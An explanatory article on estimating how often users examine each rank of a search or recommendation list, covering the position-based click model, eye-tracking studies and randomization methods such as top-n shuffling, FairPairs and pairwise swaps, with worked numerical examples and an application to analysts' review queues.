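# Randomization interventions for estimating examination probability by rank

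## Why a click log does not show what was examined

Examination probability is the chance that a person working down a ranked list looks at and considers the item at a given rank. In web search, email search, online shops and streaming services, a program called the ranker scores the available items and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. People look at the first few items far more often than at the ones below, but it is hard to find out how much more often, because the software records what people click and does not normally record what they look at.

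Click logs are still attractive because they cost almost nothing to collect and come from real users. The older way to tell good results from bad ones is to pay experts to grade them, which is slow, expensive and poorly suited to private material such as email. Hager (2026), in *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, distinguishes two defects in clicks, noise and bias. Noise arises when people click by mistake or skip things they would have liked. It shrinks as the log grows, but bias remains however large the log gets. The best-known kind of bias is position bias, in which good items low in the list tend to go unexamined and so unclicked.

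*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) reports results from a search engine over about 350,000 papers in arXiv, an online archive of academic articles. Users clicked the fifth result in about 5% of queries. When the engine moved the result it had ranked fiftieth to first or second place, users clicked it more than 5% of the time, so judging by raw click rates would make the fiftieth result seem better than the fifth.

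Over about three months and 44,399 queries, the search engine swapped neighbouring results at random and also exchanged the fiftieth result with one of the top eight. This let Radlinski and Joachims compare different results in the same position. In the lower position of a pair near the top of the page, users clicked the fiftieth result significantly less often than a result from the original top five. So the ranker had been broadly right about which results were good, and the fiftieth result almost certainly owed its extra clicks to its position. Some of that advantage may be trust bias, the tendency to judge a result more favourably because it ranks high, but much of it is presumably because more people saw the result.

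### The position-based model

The simplest account of how looking and judging combine to produce a click comes from advertising. In *Predicting Clicks*, Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno (2007) wanted to predict how often people would click a new advertisement beside search results, where the click rate can fall by as much as 90% with position. They assumed that nobody clicks an ad without seeing it, so the chance of a click is the chance that a person sees the ad multiplied by the chance that the person clicks it after seeing it. To simplify the model, they also assumed that position doesn't affect whether a person clicks an ad they have seen, and that the chance of seeing an ad depends only on its position, not on the ad itself or what surrounds it.

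This is the position-based model. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, write it for search results in a compact form:

P(click) = θ_k · γ

Here θ_k is the examination probability at rank k, which papers often call the propensity, and γ is the item's relevance to the query. Relevance here means only the chance that a person clicks the item once they have examined it, so a dull document with an enticing title can have a high γ. The model is crude, but *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) still treats it as foundational, and starts from the difficulty that nobody can observe either factor directly.

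For example, suppose a list has five ranks, and people always examine the first item and examine the fifth in 30% of list views. A list view is one showing of the list to one person. Suppose also that the ranker is good, so relevance falls steadily from top to bottom.

| Rank | Examination probability θ_k | Mean relevance γ | Click rate θ_k · γ | Click rate divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
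| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The log gives the click rate at each rank, but not the examination probability and relevance that multiply to produce it. At rank 2, the click rate of 0.28 is 0.7 × 0.4, but 1.0 × 0.28 and 0.56 × 0.5 give the same result. The same ambiguity exists at every rank, so very different accounts of the whole list fit the log exactly. Every user may examine all five items, with the lower ones having very low relevance, 0.03 at the bottom. Or all the items may have a relevance of 0.5, with very few users reaching the bottom. Infinitely many mixtures of these two accounts also reproduce every click rate in the table.

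More data does not help. Richardson and colleagues calculate that an ad with a true click rate of 5% needs 1,000 showings before one can be even 85% confident that the estimate is within 1% of it, and that sort of uncertainty does yield to patience. A billion list views would fix the click rate at rank 5 to many decimal places, and these averages would still allow any examination probability there between 0.03 and 1. As Hager puts the general point, if no document ever changes position, infinitely many combinations of bias and relevance may explain the clicks equally well. (In statistical terms the two are not identifiable from such a log.)

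One tempting shortcut is to divide every click rate by the first and read the result as the examination curve. In the example this gives 1, 0.56, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.06, while the true curve is 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The shortcut goes wrong because the divided click rate is really a product of two ratios:

(θ_k / θ_1) × (γ_k / γ_1)

where γ_k is the mean relevance at rank k. At rank 5 the second ratio is 0.1 / 0.5, or one fifth, so examination looks five times rarer than it is. The error comes entirely from the ranker having done its job and put the good items on top, which means that a better ranker makes the shortcut worse.

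A method that removes the relevance ratio still recovers only the relative examination probability, θ_k / θ_1. Halving every θ in the table and doubling every γ would leave all the click rates unchanged. In the example, θ_1 is exactly 1, so the relative and absolute probabilities are equal. On a real page θ_1 may be lower, since some people glance at a list and leave. But it cannot be higher than 1, so the relative probability is an upper bound on the absolute one. If the relative probability is 0.3, people examine that rank in at most 30% of list views.

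The ratio is enough for search engineers, who use it to correct the clicks from which a ranker learns. They weight each click by one over the examination probability of its rank. A click at rank 5 of the example would count about 3.3 times as much as a click at rank 1, to make up for clicks missed because users did not look at the result. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that multiplying every examination probability by the same constant does not change which of two rankers is rated higher.

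They also used simulated clicks to test what happens when the curve is wrong. Overstating the small probabilities at the bottom of the list did little damage, but understating them could do real harm. The shortcut understates them, and using 0.06 in place of 0.3 would make each click at rank 5 count nearly 17 times.

### Watching people's eyes

Because click logs don't record examination, researchers have tried to record it directly by tracking users' eyes. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) had Cornell undergraduates answer ten questions using Google while a camera followed their pupils and the reflection from their corneas. Such a tracker measures fixations, moments of about 200 to 300 milliseconds when the gaze rests on one spot. People take in most of what they read during fixations, because the jumps between them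 last 40 to 50 milliseconds, too short to absorb much.

The students viewed the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more, so the clicks alone would not have shown how evenly they viewed the two. Attention also dropped at around the sixth or seventh result and then stayed fairly level down to the tenth. Joachims and colleagues attribute this pattern to the screen, which typically showed only five or six results before the user had to scroll. A true examination curve can therefore have steps caused by screen height.

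Laboratory data of this kind is scarce. Of the 34 students, 29 gave usable recordings. *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search* (Granka, Joachims and Gay, 2004), an earlier report on what looks like the same experiment, has complete data for 26 people and 397 queries. The arXiv log held more than a hundred times as many queries, from people doing their ordinary work who did not know that an experiment was running.

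The eye-tracking recordings are also imperfect. The tracker recorded a prior view for 90.6% of students' clicks on the first result and 81.8% of their clicks on the sixth. People usually look at a result before clicking it, and Joachims and colleagues attribute the missing views to the tracker's limited accuracy.

Measured examination also depends on what counts as looking. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) treat an item as examined if at least one fixation lands on it, in a dataset that had dropped only fixations shorter than 60 milliseconds. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. People can rest their eyes on a line of text without considering it, and a stricter cut-off would give a lower curve from the same recordings.

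An examination curve measured under one ranker may not hold under another, so researchers may have to pay for a new laboratory study when the ranker changes. In a follow-up to the Cornell experiment, some students unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order. They scanned significantly more results than students who saw the normal order, and the average rank of their clicks was 4.03 rather than 2.66. Only five students in the reversed group gave usable recordings, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result suggests that people read further down the list when the top results disappoint them.

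The pattern of examination also does not seem to carry over between kinds of page. Kang and colleagues analysed 2,375 screens viewed by 87 people choosing films from carousels, the rows of titles that users of streaming services swipe through sideways. Attention fell from top to bottom much as it does on a search page, but it did not follow the search-page pattern from left to right. The chance that people clicked an item they had looked at also appeared to vary with the item's position, whereas the position-based model assumes that it does not.

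Cheaper equipment solves part of the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking* (2021) describes an eye-tracking study that used an online service and the participants' own webcams to test lists of products and scholarly papers. Items at the top of an ordinary list drew more attention, but the measurements were very different when one item stood out from the rest. Each participant had to grant access to their camera, which people will do for an hour's study. To follow everyday use, however, an organisation would have to film its staff or customers continuously, and an office that handles secret material would probably not approve that.

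### The analyst's queue

An intelligence agency may collect far more reports, messages or alerts than its analysts can read, and let a machine rank them. The agency then misses any item at a rank that nobody examines, whatever the item contains. It cannot detect the miss from the click log, because the log records no click both when an analyst never reached the item and when an analyst read its summary and rightly passed over it. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary search, where relevant documents go unclicked because users do not go down the list.

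In the five-rank example, a warning that the ranker wrongly places fifth has a 70% chance of going unread. An agency that relied on ratios of click rates would put the chance at 94%. Both figures are bad, but they call for different remedies. If analysts reach the lower ranks fairly often and find little there, the ranker is probably working, and the agency might spend its money on improving it further. If they almost never reach those ranks, the agency needs more analysts, a shorter queue, or a rule that occasionally sends analysts to the bottom of the list. The ratio of examination probabilities is enough for a search engineer but less useful here, because the agency also needs θ_1 to count the items that nobody read. Without θ_1, it has only an upper bound on the chance that an item was read.

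Retraining can also reinforce the error. If the agency retrains its ranker on what analysts open, items that went unread because they ranked low will count as unimportant, and the ranker will keep placing similar items low. In simulations by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, a ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved with more data, while one trained on weighted clicks performed nearly as well as a ranker trained on complete human judgments.

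Richardson and colleagues noted in 2007 that showing people the same ad at various positions would get around this problem. Because the ad's relevance stays the same, any difference in its clicks must come from the position. Search researchers have since developed working methods from this idea. Some randomly reorder live lists, and others search existing logs for items that different rankers happened to place at different ranks. The remaining questions are how well these methods measure examination, what drawbacks they have, and whether an intelligence agency could use them to learn how its analysts' scrutiny declines down a machine-ordered queue. That scrutiny ranges from leaving an item unopened to investigating it fully.

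## Shuffling the top of the list (RandTop-n)

RandTop-n is the most direct way to show the same item at many ranks. Whoever runs the list shuffles the first n items in a small share of list views and counts the clicks at each rank. *Ranking metrics on non-shuffled traffic* (2019), a paper about banners of recommended products, describes uniform shuffling as the gold standard for dealing with position bias, though often impossible or too costly. The alternatives typically need a model of how rank affects people's responses, or at least some assumptions about it. Shuffling puts good and bad items at each of the n ranks equally often, however people respond.

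### From shuffled lists to an examination curve

The experiment has four steps:

1. Pick list views at random, say 1% of them, and leave the rest in production order, the order the ranker would normally show.
2. In each chosen list, shuffle the first n items so that every possible order is equally likely. Four items have 24 possible orders and five have 120. Everything below rank n stays where it was.
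3. Record the rank at which each item appeared, the rank the ranker had given it, and any clicks.
4. For each rank from 1 to n, divide the clicks by the list views. Then divide each of these click rates by the rate at rank 1.

The count must exclude lists with fewer than n items. These lists would supply items only to the upper ranks, so if their items are better than those in longer lists, the ranks would no longer be comparable. The count must also exclude lists in which another rule overrode the shuffle, for instance by pinning an item to the top.

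To see why this works, take one list whose first n items have relevance γ_1, γ_2, …, γ_n in production order. After a uniform shuffle, each of them has the same chance, 1/n, of standing at rank k. Under the position-based model the expected click rate at rank k is therefore

(1/n) × (θ_k γ_1 + θ_k γ_2 + … + θ_k γ_n) = θ_k × (mean relevance of the n items)

Each item is equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to n, so mean relevance is the same at all of these ranks. Averaging over thousands of lists with different contents changes the mean but keeps it equal across ranks. Dividing the click rate at rank k by the click rate at rank 1 therefore cancels the mean relevance and leaves θ_k / θ_1, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how relevant any item was.

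In the five-rank example from the previous section, the mean relevance is 0.3, and the shuffle gives these results:

| Rank | True θ_k | Click rate, production order | Mean relevance after shuffling | Click rate, shuffled | Shuffled rate divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
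| 5 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The last column matches the true curve, which the same division in production order did not.

The shuffled log can also be used to evaluate the ranker. Each item appears equally often at every rank, so its average click rate is its relevance times the mean examination probability, which is 0.58 here. Users click items that the ranker had put first in 29% of shuffled views and items that it had put fifth in 5.8%, matching the true five-to-one ratio of their relevance. An intelligence agency could use one experiment to learn both how often its analysts examine the lower ranks and how relevant the items ranked there are.

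Randomization ensures that relevance is equal across ranks, but not that rank affects clicks only through examination. If trust bias also affects clicks, or if a good item at rank 1 stops people from reading rank 2, the ratios still measure the effect of rank on clicks in shuffled lists, but they no longer measure examination alone.

### What the shuffle costs

Shuffling moves less relevant items to the top, where people look most. In the example, expected clicks per list view fall from 1.04 to 0.87, or about 16%. The loss equals n times the covariance between examination and relevance across the ranks (how far the two rise and fall together), here 5 × 0.034 = 0.17. The covariance, and therefore the loss, is zero if the ranker's order is no better than chance, and it grows as the ranker improves.

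The loss of clicks also depends on n and on the share of traffic in the experiment. Shuffling only the first three items in the example would lose about 5% of clicks, but would leave ranks 4 and 5 unmeasured. If 1% of list views are in the experiment, the service loses about 0.16% of its clicks overall, though clicks still fall by 16% among the people who see shuffled lists.

Yahoo ran an early experiment of this kind in 2010. Moon, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback*, describe a week in which a small random portion of searches about breaking news returned the top four results in shuffled order. They collected 399,880 search sessions. They shuffled only four results to limit the harm, which they expected to be smaller for news than for navigational queries, where the person usually wants one particular site. Their main aim was to improve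 the ranking, and the position curve was a by-product.

That by-product included a check on the position-based model. Moon and colleagues had recorded the ranker's scores, so they could plot separate click curves for the results it had put first, second, third and fourth. On a logarithmic scale the four curves were almost parallel. The model predicts this because log(θ_k · γ) = log θ_k + log γ, so higher relevance shifts the whole curve up without changing its slope.

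Wang, Bendersky and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search*, applied the idea to a large service for searching personal documents. Each person searches a private collection, so no two people see the same email under the same query, and methods that need many views of the same query and document fail. Shuffling doesn't need these repeats because it averages over whatever items are in the lists. According to Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, the 2016 work estimated the bias from a randomization experiment, then used the estimate to reweight the clicks from which the ranker learned.

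Two years later Wang and colleagues measured how the shuffle affected users of two Google services, shuffling the top three results in email search and the top five in file storage search. They used mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across searches of 1 divided by the rank of the clicked result. A click at rank 1 scores 1 and a click at rank 5 scores 0.2, so the mean is high when people find what they want near the top. Shuffling lowered it by 13.94% in email search and by 31.04% in file storage search, compared with the production order. Both falls were statistically significant.

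The corresponding fall in the five-rank example is 16%, from 0.69 to 0.58 per click, so the file storage ranker probably separated good results from bad better than the imaginary one. The two Google figures do not show how the harm grows with n, because they come from different services. They may also understate the harm, because the measure covers only the positions people clicked, and a person who gave up without clicking does not lower it. Bendersky, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning with Sparse and Biased Feedback for Personal Search*, put the damage at up to 30% in live traffic and recommend a milder experiment that swaps pairs of results.

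In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) analysed five months of recommendations to users of Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a program for managing references. The recommender delivered about 1.6 million lists of six related articles and shuffled roughly half of them. Shuffled and unshuffled lists had no meaningful difference in average click rates. By the covariance argument, the ranker's ordering of those six articles can't have been much better than chance. The ordering still had some value, since the article rated most relevant drew about 29% more clicks than the average article at the same rank.

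Rank still affected clicks in the shuffled lists. On JabRef, users clicked the first recommendation 1.276% of the time, against an average of 0.683% over all six ranks. On Sowiport, the figures were 0.189% and 0.123%. If the position-based model holds, the average examination probability over the six ranks was 54% of the first rank's on JabRef and 65% on Sowiport. Examination therefore declined fairly slowly with rank, but the lists were short.

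Another drawback, as Ai and colleagues point out, is that the experiment takes time, runs separately from the ranker's training, and has to be repeated whenever the interface or people's habits change.

### Hotels in random order

Google and Yahoo shuffled only a few results, but the travel site Expedia put whole pages of hotels in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses data that Expedia released for a competition to improve its ranking. After Ursu removed searches with implausible prices and destinations with few searches, the data cover 166,036 hotel searches between November 2012 and June 2013. Expedia randomly assigned people to see either its own order or a random one, and just under a third of the searches have the random order. The average search shows 27 hotels, so n is far larger than in the Google tests.

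Ursu checked that the randomization had worked. The share of random-order searches stayed constant through the day, and people in the two groups were planning very similar trips. In the four destinations she tested, a hotel's past bookings strongly predicted its position on the page under Expedia's order but not under the random one. Price was weakly associated with position in three of the four random-order samples, but the association was several times weaker than under Expedia's order and seems too small to matter much.

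Clicks fell steeply with rank even though hotel quality did not. After controlling for hotel and trip characteristics, Ursu found that people were about 6.2 percentage points more likely to click a hotel in the first five places than one in place 21 or below. The advantage shrank to 2.7 points for places 6 to 10, 1.4 points for places 11 to 15 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20.

In the random-order data, hotels higher in the list sold more rooms only because more people clicked on them. After clicking, people were equally likely to book a hotel wherever it had appeared. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, and Ursu's margin of error allows for a change of only about 0.6 percentage points over thirty places. Under Expedia's own order, the booking rate per click fell further down the list, probably because Expedia had ranked the better hotels higher. An analyst with only the production log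 could have concluded instead that a low rank puts buyers off even after they have studied a hotel.

So rank affected which hotels people investigated, but apparently not what they decided afterwards. This fits the idea that rank works through examination, but does not prove that rank affects clicks only in that way. Trust bias could still add to the clicks on the first hotels, and a flat booking rate after the click would not rule that out.

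Ursu has some evidence against this possibility. Expedia often reserved the fifth, eleventh, seventeenth and twenty-third places for discounted offers from unnamed hotels. Such an offer pushes the next hotel down one place without changing its order among the hotels, so people have no new reason to think it worse. They still clicked it less often. Ursu infers that a lower place adds effort and does not lower people's expectations. With a search model, she estimates the average effect of one place at $2.64, and the later journal version of *The Power of Rankings* reports $1.92. Both are lower than typical estimates from data without a random order.

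The released data include only searches with at least one click, and Expedia oversampled searches that ended in a booking. Leaving out searches without clicks does not distort the ratios between ranks, because it divides the click rate at every rank by the same number, the probability that a search gets any click. Ursu argues that oversampling bookings also preserves the relative effect of rank. But the sampling prevents a direct comparison of the two orders, so the study cannot measure how many bookings Expedia lost by using the random order.

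### Whether people read a shuffled list differently

Shuffling results could change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Demsyn-Jones (2022) raises this objection in *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*, drawing on his work at Thumbtack, a site where people hire plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. He proposes that people choose how to read a list based on how good they expect its order to be, and revise that expectation as they see results. If the ranker is good, it makes sense to read only the top few entries. If the order looks haphazard, people may stop trusting it and, in the extreme case, examine a fixed number of entries equally closely.

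This error would be dangerous for an agency. Suppose that, in the five-rank example, analysts examine the fifth item in 30% of ordinary lists but in 60% of lists that look badly ordered. The shuffle would give an estimate of 0.6, so the agency would believe that a warning at rank 5 has a 40% chance of going unread, when the chance in the ordinary queue is 70%.

Some evidence supports this. The five eye-tracked students read further down Google results when the order was reversed. In a much larger sample, Moon and colleagues found that the ranker's second choice, when shown in second place, drew far fewer clicks with the ranker's first choice above it than on average across the shuffles. Presumably many people found what they wanted at the top and stopped. In a shuffled list of four, the first choice is above a second choice shown in second place only a third of the time, so more people read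 on. This would make the shuffled curve too flat even if nobody noticed anything odd about the order.

The extreme version of the objection, that people read random lists evenly, looks wrong, at least for ordinary consumers. If they did, clicks would not depend on rank, but on Expedia clicks fell steeply down a page of randomly ordered hotels. Collins and colleagues found that clicks on shuffled recommendations fell with rank at about the same rate as clicks on unshuffled ones. This is weaker evidence than Expedia's, because six articles of similar relevance look much the same in any order, so readers would have little reason to become suspicious.

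Collins and colleagues also looked at about 40,000 recommendations from shuffles that happened to roughly reverse the original order. Clicks shifted towards the bottom of the list, though the top kept an advantage. Moving the better articles to the bottom would shift clicks this way even if people examined each rank as often as before, so the shift doesn't show that they searched harder.

How people respond to a shuffled list probably depends on the circumstances. Collins and colleagues mention two user studies of shuffled recommendations. One found no effect of position on clicks. In the other, position mattered less than how desirable the item was when the researchers had encouraged people to examine the list closely. Analysts are trained to read closely, and they may work the same queue every day and know its subject well, so they would probably notice a disordered list sooner than someone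 booking a hotel.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by keeping n small. With n = 3, the first three results are all ones that the ranker scored highly, and most people will not notice that the third-best item came first. However, the experiment then measures only three ranks. Shuffling the top five provides no information about rank 40, which may be the rank an agency is worried about, and raising n to 40 would again give users worse results and make them suspicious.

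Using a small share of traffic also helps because someone who sees one shuffled list in a hundred has little chance to learn that the order is unreliable. This works only if the experimenter randomly selects individual list views to shuffle. Randomly selecting people and shuffling every list they see would teach them to distrust the ranker. Even rare shuffling can't prevent people from reading further down a shuffled list when they find a poor item at the top.

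The best check is to compare the curve with one from an experiment that disturbs the list less. Demsyn-Jones, for example, swapped only one pair of neighbouring professionals per list, partly to avoid changing customers' behaviour and partly because visibly poor results might have damaged Thumbtack's reputation. If readers of fully shuffled lists had adapted strongly, their curve would be flatter than the one from pair swaps. At Google the two curves nearly coincided, which suggests that readers did not adapt strongly to shuffles of three to five results, but nobody there tested a list with dozens of items out of place.

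## Swapping two results: adjacent pairs and swaps with the first rank

A swap experiment exchanges two items and leaves the rest of the list in production order. This worsens the results less than a shuffle does, and the list hardly looks disordered. Search researchers first used swaps to find out which of two results was better, and later to measure how much less often people examine one rank than another.

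### FairPairs

The swaps of neighbouring results on the arXiv search engine followed FairPairs, a method Radlinski and Joachims designed to fix a flaw in an older way of learning from clicks. When a person clicks the third result and not the second, it is reasonable to infer that they preferred the third. But people can skip only results above the one they click, so these preferences always contradict the order on the page. A ranker trained on them could satisfy them all by reversing its list.

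FairPairs has four steps:

1. Toss a coin to decide how to pair the results. Heads pairs rank 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. Tails leaves rank 1 alone and pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and exchange its two results on heads.
3. Show the list and record the clicks.
4. Whenever a person clicks the lower result of a pair, count a vote for that result over the one above it.

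No result moves by more than one place. To judge which of results A and B is more relevant, the engineer compares the clicks on A when it was just below B with the clicks on B when it was just below A. Both results are in the lower place equally often, so a difference in clicks reflects a difference in relevance. Radlinski and Joachims counted only clicks on the lower result because eye-tracking studies had found that people who click a result are more likely to have looked at the one just above it than at the one just below.

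The arXiv trial recorded 48,976 clicks on queries from 13,304 internet addresses. Besides the check with the fiftieth result, Radlinski and Joachims tested the order of the engine's top results. Users clicked the lower result of a pair more often when a swap had moved it down from the higher rank. The difference was statistically significant once they pooled the top two pairs, so on average the engine had its first three results in the right order.

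FairPairs assumes that putting a better result at a given rank raises clicks on that rank by more than it raises clicks on the rank below. The trial supported this assumption. When the fiftieth result was placed directly above another result, users were slightly less likely to click the lower one, presumably because the bad result made some of them give up. This effect was much smaller than that of a result's own relevance, and it faded quickly further down the page. It still slightly violates the position-based model, because how often users examined a rank depended a little on what was above it.

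FairPairs does not estimate θ_k and was not designed to. It compares different items at the same rank, while measuring examination requires comparing the same items at different ranks. However, its log still contains the necessary data. Each pair appears in both orders equally often, so dividing the total clicks on the lower positions by the total clicks on the upper positions would give the ratio of their examination probabilities.

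### Swapping the first result with a lower one

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel used swaps to estimate an examination curve, which they needed to weight the clicks their ranker learned from. They wanted to avoid showing anyone a fully random page, so their method picks one landmark rank and swaps the item there with the item at some other rank. When the landmark is rank 1, this is the first-rank swap, or Swap(1,k). The name Swap(1,k) comes from *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019).

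The estimate follows the item that the ranker put first. Let γ_1 be the mean relevance of such items. In the lists where chance leaves the item at the top, its click rate is θ_1 · γ_1. In the lists where chance moves it to rank k, its click rate is θ_k · γ_1. Dividing the second rate by the first gives

(θ_k · γ_1) / (θ_1 · γ_1) = θ_k / θ_1

In the five-rank example, the first item draws a click in 50% of list views at rank 1 and in 15% at rank 5, so the estimated examination probability at rank 5 is 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.3 times that at rank 1. The experimenter can ignore the item that replaced it at rank 1.

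Agarwal and colleagues show that any fixed swap probability works, not just one half, because the estimate compares rates rather than counts. The choice of which lists to alter must be entirely random, so that the first items are equally good on average in altered and unaltered lists.

Joachims and his co-authors tried this for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles. The software swapped the top article with the article at a rank drawn at random from 1 to 21. A draw of 1 left the list unchanged, so the top article kept its place in one out of 21 lists in the experiment.

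The ratios were noisy. The same engine had supplied 7,192 training clicks over three weeks, about 2,400 a week, and the swap experiment had to spread its clicks over 21 ranks. To smooth the curve, Joachims and colleagues blended each ratio with the ordinary click rate at that rank divided by the click rate at rank 1. They gave every rank below 21 the same value as rank 21. The smoothed curve fell to about 0.12.

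That blending reintroduces the shortcut of attributing fewer clicks at lower ranks to inattentive readers when good ranking is partly responsible. The figure of 0.12 is therefore probably too low, and in their simulations underestimates did more harm than overestimates.

The curve was still good enough for its purpose. Joachims and colleagues used it to train a ranker, which they tested by interleaving, a method that merges two rankers' results into one list and counts the clicks on each ranker's results. The new ranker won 87 queries, lost 48 and tied 83 against the hand-tuned production ranker. Against a ranker trained on unweighted clicks, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. A search engine can evidently benefit from a rough curve, but such a curve is less useful to an agency that wants to know how many warnings go unread, particularly if part of each estimate comes from the biased log that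 the experiment was supposed to replace.

### Swapping neighbours and multiplying the ratios

Wang and colleagues' RandPair scheme swaps only neighbouring results, as Craswell and colleagues had done in 2008 to compare models of how people click. For a chosen rank k, the software swaps the items at ranks k−1 and k in half of the list views. Each item then appears at each of the two ranks equally often, so both ranks have the same mean relevance, m. The click rates are θ_{k−1} · m and θ_k · m, and dividing the lower rank's rate by the upper rank's gives θ_k / θ_{k−1}.

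This compares rank k only with the rank above it. To get back to rank 1, Wang and colleagues repeat the experiment for every pair in separate traffic and multiply the results:

θ_k / θ_1 = (θ_2 / θ_1) × (θ_3 / θ_2) × … × (θ_k / θ_{k−1})

Every probability between the first and the last appears once above a line and once below one, so all of them cancel. The five-rank example gives these figures:

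| Ranks swapped | Mean relevance of the pair | Click rate, upper rank | Click rate, lower rank | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.315 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.175 | 0.714 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The last column recovers the true curve. Mean relevance falls from one pair to the next, whereas a shuffle gives every rank the same mixture of good and bad items. This makes no difference under the position-based model, because the ratio between two ranks is the same whatever items are shown there. If the ratio depended on the items, RandPair and RandTop-n could give different curves, so running both on the same service tests the model.

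Wang and colleagues carried out that test on Google's email and file storage search. The two curves agreed closely on both services, over three ranks for email and five for files. They take this as confirmation that the position-based model is reasonable, and they use the RandPair curve as the ground truth to judge other methods. As expected, raw click rates fell more steeply than the RandPair curve.

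The agreement does not rule out trust bias, which would steepen both curves equally if it raised clicks on rank 1 by the same proportion for every item.

The swaps did much less harm than the shuffles, but swapping ranks 1 and 2 still lowered mean reciprocal rank by 6.80% in email search and by 12.44% in file storage search. The email drop is about half the drop from shuffling three results, and the file storage drop is about two fifths of the drop from shuffling five. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a 2020 survey of the field, likewise describes pair swaps as easing the problem without removing it.

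None of the swaps further down had a statistically significant effect. The measured changes ranged from a 0.56% fall for ranks 2 and 3 in email search to a 3.75% rise for the same ranks in file storage search. Swapping the second and third results is unlikely to help users, and Wang and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to the small number of clicks at lower ranks. But if chance can produce an apparent gain of nearly 4%, it can also hide a loss of that size, so the swaps may have done harm that was too small to detect with that much data.

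There is a good reason to expect the harm to shrink, though. Exchanging the items at ranks i and j costs, in expected clicks,

(θ_i − θ_j) × (γ_i − γ_j)

Near the top of a list, examination and relevance usually both fall steeply from one rank to the next. Further down, both differences are small, and their product is even smaller.

### Thumbtack's programme

Demsyn-Jones describes a complete RandPair programme at Thumbtack. He counted contacts instead of clicks. A customer makes a contact by choosing a professional, answering some questions about the job and sending the answers with a message.

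Thumbtack also tracked scrolling, so it knew which professionals had appeared on each customer's screen. Demsyn-Jones did not think this could replace an experiment. Even in searches where the customer had scrolled through ten or more professionals, contacts fell with rank faster than the company's estimate of quality did. People can scroll past an entry without considering it. He also considered statistical ways to separate the effects of position and quality in ordinary logs, but preferred randomization because it left little room for error and its simplicity would convince colleagues.

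Half of the traffic kept the production order throughout, so the company could measure the loss caused by the programme with its existing A/B testing tools. In the other half, the software picked one of eleven swaps at random for each search. Ten of them exchanged neighbours, from ranks 1 and 2 down to ranks 10 and 11, and the eleventh exchanged ranks 11 and 19. Each swap received about 4.55% of all traffic and went ahead only if the list contained both ranks.

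Demsyn-Jones swapped rank 11 with rank 19 because of the site's layout, which showed ten professionals per page. He had calculated beforehand how much data each comparison would need, using what he considered a cautious assumption that position accounted for half of the observed difference in contacts between neighbouring ranks. On the second page, contacts were so rare and neighbouring ranks so similar that he could not have told them apart in a reasonable time. A single swap of 11 with 19 measures the total drop between those ranks, which the analyst can then divide among the ranks in between. He stopped at rank 19 because contacts rise again at the bottom of a page, so a swap with rank 20 would have mixed that rise with the decline he wanted to measure.

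#### Correcting for rare swaps

Google's version of RandPair swaps each pair half the time. Thumbtack swapped any given pair in less than 5% of searches, so the upper rank nearly always still held the better professional. Dividing the contacts at one rank by the contacts at the other would therefore reproduce most of the original bias. Suppose ranks 4 and 5 of the five-rank example swap in 4.55% of list views. The ratio of their click rates is then 0.40, which is close to the 0.375 from the production log without swaps and far from the true ratio of 0.75.

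Demsyn-Jones therefore calculates four separate rates, according to where the ranker had put the professional and where the customer saw them. He then gives ordinary and swapped lists equal weight, however many of each there were:

- estimate for rank k = ½ × (rate for those who stayed at k + rate for those who moved up from k+1)
- estimate for rank k+1 = ½ × (rate for those who stayed at k+1 + rate for those who moved down from k)

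In the example, the item that stays at rank 4 gets a click in 8% of list views, and the item that moves up from rank 5 gets one in 4%, for an average of 6%. At rank 5, the item that stays gets a click in 3% of list views, and the item that moves down from rank 4 gets one in 6%, for an average of 4.5%. Dividing 4.5 by 6 gives the expected ratio of 0.75.

The correction works for any swap rate above zero, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of swapped lists. Half of each average comes from these lists, which are scarce, so the precision of the result depends mainly on how many there are. The far more numerous unswapped lists add little precision.

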